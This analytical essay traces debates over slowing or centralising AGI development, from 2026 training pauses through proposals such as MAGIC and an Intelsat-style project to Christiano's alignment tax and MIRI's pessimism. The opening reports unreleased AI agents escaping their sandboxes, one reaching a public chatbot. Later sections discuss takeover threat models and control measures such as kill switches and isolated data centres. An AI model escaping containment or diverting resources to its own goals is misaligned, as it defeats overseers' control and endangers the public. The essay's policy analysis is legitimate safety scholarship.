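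OpenAI slowed down in August 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards, on models that OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Brockman later said that OpenAI had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

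OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got out of its sandbox and reached a public chatbot. This time it paused training and testing of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic paused some riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer and delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article drawing on TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said it had decided on the delay independently of any security incidents.

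Both companies were willing to accept some delay, which suggests that competition doesn't make every pause impossible. Six weeks is nearly as long as the median leading model keeps its lead. But six weeks is only about 6% of the two years Yudkowsky estimated for alignment, and two weeks is about 2%.

OpenAI's pauses also came after its agents had escaped, when carrying on could have caused more break-ins, lawsuits and government investigations. Even a company that cared only about its own survival might stop in that situation. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of voluntary caution, if the company's explanation is right, but outsiders can't easily tell how much progress it lost.

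OpenAI may also have given up less by pausing training than it seemed. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Computers not training a new model could presumably serve some existing customers.

Both companies kept releasing advanced models while calling for a slower pace, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The pauses therefore give little indication of whether either company would stop for a year while a rival overtook it, or help that rival finish.

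### Calls for everyone to slow down

A shared slowdown would put each company at less of a disadvantage, because its rivals would lose time too. OpenAI's leaders had suggested this in May 2023, in the post *Governance of superintelligence*. Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* described two of their options, a project led by governments and a collective agreement to limit how quickly AI capabilities grew. OpenAI's leaders also wanted an international body to inspect systems and enforce safety standards. They thought stopping AI altogether would need something like worldwide surveillance, and that even this might fail.

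Siddiqui reported that by September 2026, Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rival companies. On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and to coordinate their pace, and called for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

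Altman then said "pacing" did not mean "stopping". In a statement reported in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said OpenAI now wrote a safety case, an explicit argument that the work was safe enough, before major reinforcement learning runs. He accepted that this would slow OpenAI down. He also said companies could start without new laws or an exemption from competition law, though he thought international coordination would need governments.

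The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that in October, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed for a common pace of development. It expresses doubt that all the leading developers would easily agree on one.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman hoped this would stop a cautious company from falling behind a careless one.

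They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2. Perplexity is useful because it can show steady progress even when a model's other abilities appear suddenly.

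Such scores would be much less useful as the basis of an agreement between competitors. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted that they are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay below a limit while making its system considerably more capable. OpenAI published its own scores, but outsiders could not check them.

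Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said where its proposed first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it. A company that stopped at the limit would have to trust its rivals to stop too, and Askell and colleagues had already explained how fragile that trust could be.

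People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes Altman and Brockman rejecting the idea of "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". They wanted many companies to succeed under the same safety rules. In 2018, OpenAI had said it was prepared to help another company win. Under the new proposal, OpenAI would give up less because it could keep competing, but every other leading developer would have to agree.

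## A joint public or international AGI project

Rivals unwilling to step aside or slow down could still pool their researchers and computers in one AGI project. Whether governments or companies formed it, the project would lead because it had no serious competitor. In the timing argument, pooling should shorten U, the time the project needs to build a system. It also removes each competitor that joins from the rivals used to determine R, the time the fastest careless rival needs. The project would not have to be cleverer than everyone else, as the Singularity Institute hoped to be, but nearly everyone who could build AGI would have to take part, or somebody would have to stop those who didn't.

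### Bostrom's case for collaboration

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued for collaboration on AI development. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a summary for the book's online reading group, he expected collaboration to make developers more careful and to slow development, which would give everyone longer to respond. He also thought it would let teams share ideas about safety, reduce the damage from conflict over the race, and spread the benefits to more people.

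Bostrom suggested that countries might find it easier than expected to agree on sharing those benefits, because people usually gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer. Suppose two equally matched countries are competing for a prize of 100, and each values its winnings at the square root of the amount. Half the prize for certain is worth √50, or about 7.1, while an even chance of winning everything is worth only ½ × √100 = 5. But he noted that this might change if, for example, wealth could buy a longer life. If each country valued its winnings in proportion to the amount, both options would be worth 50, and the countries would need another reason to share, such as safety.

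Bostrom wanted collaboration to start early, while nobody knew who would benefit most from it. This was difficult because few people yet thought the project important. For the time being, he proposed a "common good principle", under which people should build superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity and serve widely shared ethical ideals.

A principle like that is easy to endorse. One reader in the discussion expected everybody to support it until somebody gained an advantage, after which nobody would share. OpenAI later promised in its Charter to use AGI for the benefit of all, but it kept competing.

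Bostrom also thought that an international project might deserve almost infeasibly tight security, including near-complete isolation from the world. Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote the OpenAI paper on cooperation, objected that this makes less sense if building AI is slow and incremental. A secluded team can perhaps keep a breakthrough to itself for a few months, but would have trouble staying isolated for decades while the rest of the field caught up.

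A software developer in the same discussion worried that the project would produce bad software. In his experience, the best programs came from small teams who knew one another well and worked in one office. He suggested that one core team write the AI while outside teams studied its work and looked for flaws. That would keep some of the international oversight without having a committee write the code, but the outside teams would need to know the design, so more people could leak it.

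### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself, had a more specific idea of what a joint project might make. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work, help to end disease and scarcity, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In the meantime, humanity could work out how to build that successor safely. The abstract of *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) also allows for a nanny that prevents vastly superhuman AI forever.

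When critics said that installing the nanny would require a world government, Goertzel answered that it would, "sort of". Either one group would install it without asking anybody, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they ever had. He expected cooperation to become much easier once leaders understood the risks.

Goertzel thought a nanny would be far easier to build than an AI that could redesign itself and keep friendly goals. But Muehlhauser and Salamon suggested that making a nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI, according to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*. Goertzel's own list of goals supports their view, because he wanted the nanny to avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. To follow that rule, it would have to predict what billions of people would think with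 better information, which is a large part of what Coherent Extrapolated Volition would require an AI to do.

### A laboratory, a secret programme or a monopoly

A joint project could be an open scientific laboratory, a secret state programme, or a monopoly whose members ban all other work.

In a 2017 *New York Times* article, the psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus called for a laboratory where an international effort would teach machines to read, with the result as a public good. He envied the physicists at CERN, who had thousands of colleagues, billions of dollars and a few clearly defined goals. He wrote that university AI laboratories were too small for big problems and that companies concentrated on narrow ones, such as placing advertisements.

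Marcus favoured the CERN model because he worried that progress was slow, whereas Hassabis later favoured it for the sake of caution. Companies have since built language models that read far better than the sixth-grader Marcus used as a standard, largely by scaling up the deep learning he thought inadequate. The remaining arguments for a public laboratory concern safety and who benefits.

An AI laboratory modeled on CERN would not give a careful project much of a lead. CERN publishes its results and doesn't need to stop anyone from building a rival collider, because hardly anyone has the money. The AI laboratory would start behind several companies, and publishing its results would help them.

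A secret programme could gain a lead over foreign competitors by concentrating one country's resources and hiding the results, but those competitors would have strong reason to respond. A joint monopoly would remove the competition by agreement, so it would require the most cooperation from its members.

| | Laboratory like CERN | Secret state programme | Joint monopoly with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
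| Membership | Any country willing to pay | One country, perhaps with close allies | Ideally every country that could build or host advanced AI |
| Control | A council of member states | The government that pays for it | An international body whose voting rules members must negotiate |
| Verification | Very little, since members may work elsewhere too | Spying on rivals | Checks on data centres and chips in every member country |
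| Security | Low, because it publishes | Very high, against foreign spies | Very high, against outsiders and members' own spies |
| Action against outsiders | None | Racing, export controls or sabotage | Export controls, exclusion from trade, perhaps force |

### What the nuclear precedents suggest

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cites the Manhattan Project, the usual example of a secret programme, as evidence that information can stay secret even in a project with about 130,000 workers at its peak. But most of those workers did not know what they were making. Several of the much smaller number who did, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed information to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely followed the American design. The Soviet Union still needed years to produce the plutonium, whereas someone who stole an AI system would need only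 enough computers to run it.

The Manhattan Project also didn't slow down after its competitor, Germany, surrendered in May 1945, and its scientists tested a bomb that July. The early AGI planners assumed that a project without a close rival would use the extra time for safety, but a project that has spent years racing may continue at the same pace.

The United States also treated its partners in the Manhattan Project, Britain and Canada, badly. An American law of 1946 cut off most cooperation with them, and Britain built its own bomb. Countries that joined an American AGI project would have good reason to ask what would happen to them once it succeeded.

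The plan Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations the same year was closer to a joint monopoly. An international authority would have controlled the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere and inspected countries for violations. No country could have used a veto to escape punishment. The United States would have given up its bombs once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto.

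A ban on AGI projects would raise the same dispute about who goes first. A country that was behind would have to stop its own work and admit inspectors while the leader still had the best system. If the leader handed over its system first, it would have to trust everyone else to stop.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In his 2017 document on the six requirements, Yudkowsky agreed that a single global project would be ideal. The project would have vastly more computing power and talent than anyone else, something would prevent others from racing it, and it could spend an extra ten years or more on alignment. He listed such a project under "Unrealistic", a level above "excellent", and thought only a much more competent civilization could manage it.

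He did not believe anyone could create such a project with leaders who understood alignment and would put humanity first. He advised people not to try, because a failed attempt would leave behind a dangerous new competitor with a government's money.

Yudkowsky was almost as worried about what such a project would do if it succeeded. The first safe AGI would be too limited to defend against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to keep stopping everyone else from building one. Anybody would need their permission to use superhuman science, for example to upload people or enhance human intelligence. If the operators decided that minds running on computers weren't people, almost everyone in the future might have no rights. Yudkowsky thought this outcome could be much worse than extinction, and that a vote in favour of it would not make it legitimate.

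His objection is strongest against anyone who assumes that an international project would be careful. It is weaker as a reason to prefer companies, since he thought their leaders were inadequate too, and somebody will be in charge of an AGI whoever builds it. Whether his prediction about failed attempts holds depends on how they fail. A collapsed treaty negotiation leaves no new AI laboratory behind, but a partly international project with its own data centres might.

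### MAGIC and a ban on everyone else

Six years later, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a joint monopoly, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. *Taking control* (2023) recommended combining MAGIC with a global limit on computing power, so that its researchers could study how to control powerful systems without racing competitors.

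MAGIC's safety plan was to begin with models about as capable as the best existing ones and try to make provably safe versions. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable, but it would stop and wait for a breakthrough if it could not prove that they were safe. It would begin with narrow systems for science and medicine, then share the results with all members.

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that the safer designs they envision could not compete with ordinary models that use more computing power. The laboratory would not be enough without the ban, because developers in a competitive market would choose the more capable but less safe system.

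Member governments would make cloud companies block any training run above a set size. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ operations. The governments would also track advanced chips and stop sales of these chips, and of the machines that make them, to countries that refused to take part.

The limit would have to fall over time, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge, because better methods let developers do more with the same computers. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps halving about every eight months, the rate estimated earlier, a limit meant to hold capabilities steady for the ten extra years Yudkowsky wanted would have to fall by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, to roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single Nvidia H100, a chip companies were already using in 2023, can perform that many operations in about a day.

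The ban would probably also slow research into better methods, so the actual limit might not have to fall as far. But the calculation suggests that a ban based on training size could give a project several years much more easily than several decades. Governments can monitor large data centres, but they could not monitor every computer with one good chip.

MAGIC's security would be close to Yudkowsky's standards. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, its scientists would each know only part of the work, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting MAGIC in a neutral place such as Singapore. They recognize that wide membership conflicts with tight security, so they would let many countries join the ban but let only a few people see the most sensitive research.

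Even safety research could be dangerous if it leaked. If MAGIC found a way to get the same performance from a smaller and more understandable model, somebody else could apply the method to the largest existing model and get a far more capable one. MAGIC would have to check its safety work before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries.

The paper compares the plan with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Industry could replace those chemicals with others, and doing so did not threaten any country's military position. MAGIC would have to ask governments to give up something they might consider decisive in a war, before anyone has invented a safe replacement.

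Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and a few others might start with national bans, but they do not otherwise discuss whether governments would agree. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky argued that even a handful of major governments could not stop others from building AGI unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. MAGIC relies on trade restrictions, which a country able to make its own chips could resist. Hausenloy and colleagues also say little about how MAGIC would recognize someone who could lead the alignment work, which was Yudkowsky's hardest requirement.

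### One project in order to win

Other people wanted a single project to beat China. In his essay series "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI development before the end of the decade. He thought that if the United States had a comfortable lead over China, it could use some of that time to work on safety. This is the timing argument with a country in place of the careful project, and it has the same weakness, because the lead helps with safety only if the project's leaders choose to use it that way.

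In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined whether merging would produce the lead. Pooling the West's computing power should make the project faster. But the project would probably be more bureaucratic, and China might merge its own projects in response. For example, if the United States starts a year ahead, merging saves it six months, bureaucracy slows it by three, and China's merger saves China four, the new lead is 12 + 6 − 3 − 4 = 11 months, one month less than before.

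A longer lead might not make the project more cautious, either. If politicians have justified the project by the need to beat China, they will find it harder to explain why it should stop for six months when it is close to winning.

Hadshar and Davidson thought it was unclear whether a single project would be more secure. One project has fewer systems to defend and can expect more help from the government, but it attracts more determined spies, possibly before its defences are ready. If it becomes big enough, it may have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects would.

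They tentatively concluded that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. With no competing projects, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone had secretly made the AI loyal to a particular leader. They also thought governments could regulate the worst effects of competition between Western companies.

That conclusion depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and said a higher estimate might change their conclusion. Someone who thinks misalignment is the likely outcome would care much more about ending the race, and might accept a greater risk of dictatorship to do it.

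"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) makes a different objection to a race for a monopoly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that if the United States tried to build a system that could dominate a rival power, the rival would try to stop it, and could hack the project or attack its data centres. They expected the threat of sabotage to discourage any major power from trying, much as nuclear weapons discourage a first strike.

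Their strategy aims at stability between the major powers, so it does not give a careful project the long lead the early plans called for. It would work best if AI improved slowly enough for governments to notice a dangerous project and sabotage it in time. In a takeoff lasting days, they might act too late.

### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill looked for a version that the United States might accept. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because they help make advanced chips. The founders would ban work on the most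 advanced models outside the project, and the project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI.

MacAskill wanted both safety and American leadership. He hoped a temporary monopoly would let the project pause for a few months at a time during the most dangerous period, and that the other members would stop the United States from becoming a dictatorship with an AGI. Countries outside the project could share in the profits and buy access to its AI if they stopped training frontier models themselves. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. He would invite China to join, but not as a founding member, because he assumed the United States would not accept it as one.

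The project would train models with perhaps three or ten times as much computing power as anybody would otherwise use. At the eight-month rate, a threefold advantage equals about 13 months of progress in methods, and a tenfold advantage about 27 months, slightly more than the two years Yudkowsky wanted. This would also bring AGI closer, which MacAskill accepted in return for more control over when to stop. But he expected the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so a tenfold advantage might then cost $10 trillion.

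MacAskill responds to the problem of command by arguing that a coalition of democracies is safer than a single democracy. Each member would fear domination by the others and insist on checks, and a majority of democratic leaders is less likely to want dictatorship than a single leader picked at random. For example, if each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five did would be about 0.09%.

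That protection would be strongest if every member's vote counted equally, but under this plan the United States would have 52% of the votes and could make most decisions alone. For those decisions, the 10% chance for its own leader is the one that matters. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need five partners, and any four of the other founders could block it.

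The founders' agreement matters more than the share of votes. Companies could buy some of the 23% of equity left for later investors, but only countries could vote. If companies bought all of it and the project excluded those shares from the vote count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5%, which is more than two thirds.

MacAskill's examples of major decisions do not include how long to pause for safety, so the United States might decide that by itself. The other founders could intervene more crudely, because their leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt its models and divide the pieces among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could reassemble them. These safeguards are meant to prevent a repeat of 1946, when the United States kept the results of a joint project for itself.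 They would work only if American engineers could not secretly make another copy.

Intelsat is an imperfect model. It shared all its technical information, which an AGI project could not safely do, as a commenter on Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* points out. According to the paper, Intelsat faced competition from the 1970s onwards, and its members privatized it in 2001. A satellite organization could survive competition, but a careful AGI project might need to keep its monopoly until it had finished the alignment work.

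### Bostrom's alternative, and where governments stand

Bostrom's position has moved closer to the status quo since 2014. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies, regulated by governments and open to investors worldwide. Bostrom thought a project run by something like the United Nations would be fairer but probably too slow to compete, and that today's powerful countries and companies had little reason to support it. He also asked how such a project would keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries.

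Bostrom argued that international ownership would be less unequal than an American government project. He compared them using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1 when one person owns everything. If Americans, who are about 4.2% of the world's population, shared a project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom guessed that the figure for global share ownership was 0.90 to 0.92.

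But control could be much less equal than ownership, so investors around the world might have little say in the project. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while shares in a special class that might go to the founders carry 1,000. If the founders held all the special shares, and these made up only 0.1% of the total, they would have just over half the votes.

He left open the choice between one company and several. Governments could help a single company get far ahead by subsidizing it and restricting its competitors' access to chips. Several companies would still be racing each other, so any extra time for safety would have to come from regulation or an agreement between governments.

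As of 2025, Bostrom knew of no national government or international organization running a project at the frontier of AGI. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but a dialogue does not put either country's researchers or computers into a shared project. Any joint monopoly would need a way for each country to check that the other had stopped a dangerous training run, and talks like these could eventually settle how to do that.

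## How researchers dropped the assumption, 2015 to 2022

Some people who worried about AGI never counted on a single careful project. Hanson argued in 2008 that many teams would share the progress, and from about 2015 Paul Christiano wanted alignment methods that would be practical for any company, whether or not it was in the lead. MIRI's leaders still thought the world needed a careful project with a long lead, but by 2022 they no longer expected one to appear, or to succeed if it did.

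### Making aligned systems competitive

Christiano's essay *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* separates technical solutions from social ones. A technical solution is an AI system that does what its users want and is about as cheap and effective as anything else people could build. Social solutions keep people from using cheaper but unsafe systems. For example, researchers might agree to favour safe AI, or governments might restrict unsafe AI. A very safety-conscious project might also get so far ahead that it could use a safe system even if it was inefficient. Most of the early plans relied on such a project, but Christiano listed it as just one of several social solutions, and he was sceptical of most of them.

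He used a simple model to show why the cost of safety matters. Suppose an unaligned system produces 100 units of work on a company's budget but diverts 10 of them to goals it picked up in training, leaving the company 90. An aligned system diverts nothing, but each unit costs more by a percentage called the alignment tax. With a 5% tax, the same budget buys 100/1.05, or about 95 units. With a 100% tax, it buys 50.

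| | Unaligned | Aligned, 5% tax | Aligned, 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work produced | 100 | 95 | 50 |
| Work diverted | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Work the company gets | 90 | 95 | 50 |

With the 5% tax, even a company that cares only about profit should choose the aligned system. With the 100% tax, it would give up 40 units by being careful.

If the company didn't notice the diversion, it would think it was choosing between 100 units and 95, and might take the unaligned system. A fine worth slightly more than 5 units would change its mind, whereas with the 100% tax the fine would have to be worth more than 50. A small tax therefore makes safety possible with fairly weak laws and ordinary public pressure.

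Even with a small tax, a careful project could still lose a race to a rival that skipped the alignment work. Adding 5% to a four-year project delays it by about ten weeks, which is longer than the median leading model has recently kept its lead. Christiano's approach works only if most rivals use the aligned version too, and they are much more likely to do so when the tax is small.

He thought society had a good chance of coping with a 10% gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe systems, but probably not with a tenfold one. Unsafe systems ten times as productive would multiply their share of the world's resources by roughly 30 to 1,000 in a decade, so even a few careless investors could cause serious trouble. A 100% tax is a twofold gap, which falls between those two cases.

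Christiano made an exception for a very fast takeoff. If the first developer could take over the world in a week, a safe system that was ten times less efficient might do it in ten weeks, and the delay would matter only if a rival was close behind. He thought such a takeoff unlikely. People who expected one could accept a much greater loss of efficiency for the sake of safety than he could, which partly explains why MIRI was willing to plan for a slow and restricted system.

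In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) described the research goal as taking whatever AI techniques work and producing an aligned version that is nearly as efficient and stays so as the techniques improve. In his main proposal, a human expert trains a weak AI agent. The two then work together, taking longer over each decision than the agent would alone, and use their better decisions to train a stronger agent. Repeating these steps might produce a very capable system that still does what people want. Christiano listed several unsolved problems, including how to ensure that the human and the agent together outperform the agent alone without losing alignment.

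Elsewhere he hoped for even more, that the share of resources spent on alignment would fall towards zero as systems became more powerful. He admitted this might be impossible. But he thought researchers could tell fairly easily whether a method was roughly competitive, and could easily fool themselves about the resources an uncompetitive one would need. If the research failed, a clear explanation of why might at least persuade AI developers to coordinate.

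Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had debated these questions for years, thought Christiano was too optimistic. He expected aligned systems to take more resources to design, maintain and secure, because they have to keep track of complicated human values while an unaligned AI can pursue something simple. He also noted that Christiano wanted only to match unaligned AI, whereas MIRI wanted to beat it before it could improve itself.

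Christiano agreed that alignment would take extra work. He thought both 0.1% and 1,000% more work were plausible, and saw no strong argument for the higher figure. In an August 2019 talk, he called this extra work the "alignment tax" and credited the idea to Yudkowsky, who expected the tax to be much higher.

### Drexler's many services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, was a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, challenged the idea that very advanced AI would be a single mind pursuing its own goals. He expected people to develop a growing range of AI services, each performing particular tasks.

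His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), argue that AI can gradually automate the research and development that produces AI systems, because AI performs tasks and research and development is a collection of tasks. Better AI would then speed up the development of still better AI, until there were services for nearly everything people want done. The industry as a whole could therefore do anything an AGI could, because it could quickly develop a service for any new task.

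Suppose a company wants a better battery. One AI service might search the scientific literature for promising materials, another might simulate them, and a third might design the factory. If the company needs a chemical test that nobody has automated, a service that develops AI could build a service to perform it. People would choose the goal and decide what to do with the results.

A single AI service could be far better than any human at its job and still be fairly safe. *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate, which might handle puns in hundreds of languages but would have no goal of taking over the world.

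The Singularity Institute had imagined one system rewriting its own code. In Drexler's account, AI improves AI through many laboratories, companies and tools, so there may be no moment when one project has an AGI and no one else has anything comparable. A company could lead in drug design, be far behind in chip design, and buy the services it lacked.

This weakens the argument for a single winner, but leads are still a concern. A company that automated AI research first and kept its tools private could pull ahead much as Bostrom had described, even if those tools were a collection of separate services. Somebody could also combine services into an agent with long-term goals. Drexler accepted this and treated agents as "a class of service-providing products". He hoped that people would already have very capable services when dangerous agents appeared. Like Yudkowsky's majority of Friendly AIs,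 those services would not be enough if one careless agent could do catastrophic damage before anyone reacted.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which came out of several months of conversations with Drexler, calls his ideas important but is sceptical about many of his conclusions. A single general system might be cheaper to develop than thousands of narrow ones, or better at long projects in which every part affects the others.

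Drexler wrote four years later that his picture of how AI would develop fit reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He has a fair case, since companies sell AI as a service and use it in their own research. But the same model can translate, write code and give legal advice, so the services are much less specialized than he expected, and companies now also sell agents built on those models.

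### Which routes needed a lead

By 2019, alignment researchers were working towards several different futures without always saying so. In "AI Safety 'Success Stories'", Dai described five of them and compared what each would need.

A "sovereign singleton" is an autonomous superintelligence that takes over the world and runs it according to human values, much as the Singularity Institute had planned. A "pivotal tool" carries out one limited but decisive job and waits for further orders, as in MIRI's plan. A "corrigible contender", which is close to what Christiano wanted, follows its users' short-term wishes and competes with other AIs, including unaligned ones.

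In the "interim quality-of-life improver" route, the world's major powers agree to limit AI, which gives researchers time to make AGI safe. Meanwhile, people use weaker, safer systems to cure diseases and solve other urgent problems. Finally, a project with a small lead might use a "research assistant" to extend that lead, then move on to one of the other routes.

| Route | Lead needed | Restricted access to the AI | Strong global coordination | Can accept weaker performance for safety |
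|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pivotal tool | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrigible contender | None | No | No | No |
| Interim quality-of-life improver | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research assistant | Low | Yes | No | Some |

Restricted access is the closest thing to secrecy in Dai's comparison. The corrigible contender is the only route that needs no lead, no restricted access and no global agreement, and the only one that cannot accept any loss of performance. Dai's ratings therefore support Christiano's reason for wanting competitive systems, which is that careful developers have to keep up with careless ones if nobody can hold the careless ones back.

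Dai rated the alignment work required for the pivotal tool as medium in difficulty, compared with high for the contender and very high for the sovereign. This helps to explain MIRI's interest in the tool. But he also thought it relied heavily on the people giving the orders. One reader disputed this, imagining that highly competent and careful people would be in charge. Dai replied that such people would make a disaster less likely, but the plan would still rely on them just as much. Like that reader, the early plans often took the project's good character for granted, although it was one of the hardest things to arrange.

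The ratings were rough, and some depended on other assumptions. Dai credited the quality-of-life story to Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, who thought it might need little coordination if the safe systems turned out to be competitive. Dai left Drexler's services out of the table because he could not picture them clearly enough as a success story.

### How MIRI lost confidence in its plan

In November 2018, Nate Soares announced that MIRI would keep its new research private by default. He worried that some of it might help others build AGI sooner. He also thought the policy would let researchers think more freely, because they would not have to ask whether each idea was safe to share, and would save them the time they spent explaining their work to outsiders.

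MIRI was still confident at that point. It was excited about research it had begun in 2017 and was hiring engineers to work on it. But secrecy made the work hard to assess, and very few people outside MIRI could point out mistakes or build on its results.

In December 2020, MIRI reported that the research its leaders had been most excited about had made limited progress that year. They were shifting much of their attention to looking for more promising approaches. Because most of the work was private, outsiders could hardly tell whether the ideas were wrong or needed more time.

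Yudkowsky was much bleaker in a September 2021 online chat with invited guests, which MIRI published that November. He did not think hard work alone would solve the problem. He blamed technical difficulty more than racing, because he thought even coordinated projects could not hold off other developers for long.

One participant said this sounded like a coordination problem, because humanity could solve it by agreeing not to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he had not been considering a humanity with "a collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a world that shut down its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but he did not think the real world would ever do that. Given the levels of cooperation he thought possible, he considered the problem technical.

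When another participant restated the timing argument, Yudkowsky said he expected DeepMind to build AGI first. If nobody stole its code, someone else would follow about a year later. If the second developer was Anthropic, it might also hold back. But within another couple of years, he said, Facebook, hobbyists and several intelligence agencies could have AGI, and one of them would run it at full power even if the earlier developers had not.

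Racing was therefore part of the problem, but ending the race between the leading companies would not have made the plan work. Suppose alignment takes ten years and the careful projects have a two-year lead. If they cooperate and gain another two years, they are still six years short. If a breakthrough cuts the alignment work to three years, cooperating leaves them with a year to spare instead of a year short. Yudkowsky called the missing breakthrough a "miracle" and expected a lot of work to remain even with one.

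Yudkowsky dismissed the idea of slowing AI by frightening the public. He asked what two more years would be for "if we all die at the end", and thought frightened voters might get a government AGI project instead of a pause. A participant said that public opposition had probably delayed the genetic modification of humans by much more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had controlled this opposition and that it had blocked good uses along with bad ones. That is a reasonable warning, but he undervalued the delay. If nobody knows how to align an AGI, extra years at least give people more chances to find out.

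Yudkowsky still wanted a secretive project. He told the group that he had a few ideas to test in machine learning, but needed trustworthy colleagues and a guarantee that nobody would publish the work. Five people in a closed-off part of Anthropic might have been a start. He also wanted DeepMind to let researchers keep discoveries from the rest of the company without hurting their careers. He still believed in the early plan's conditions but no longer expected anyone to meet them in time.

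Yudkowsky added a preface after Andrew Critch reminded him that pessimism could be self-fulfilling, since people who think cooperation is impossible will not try it. He wrote that some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world, and that even one extra year was worth having.

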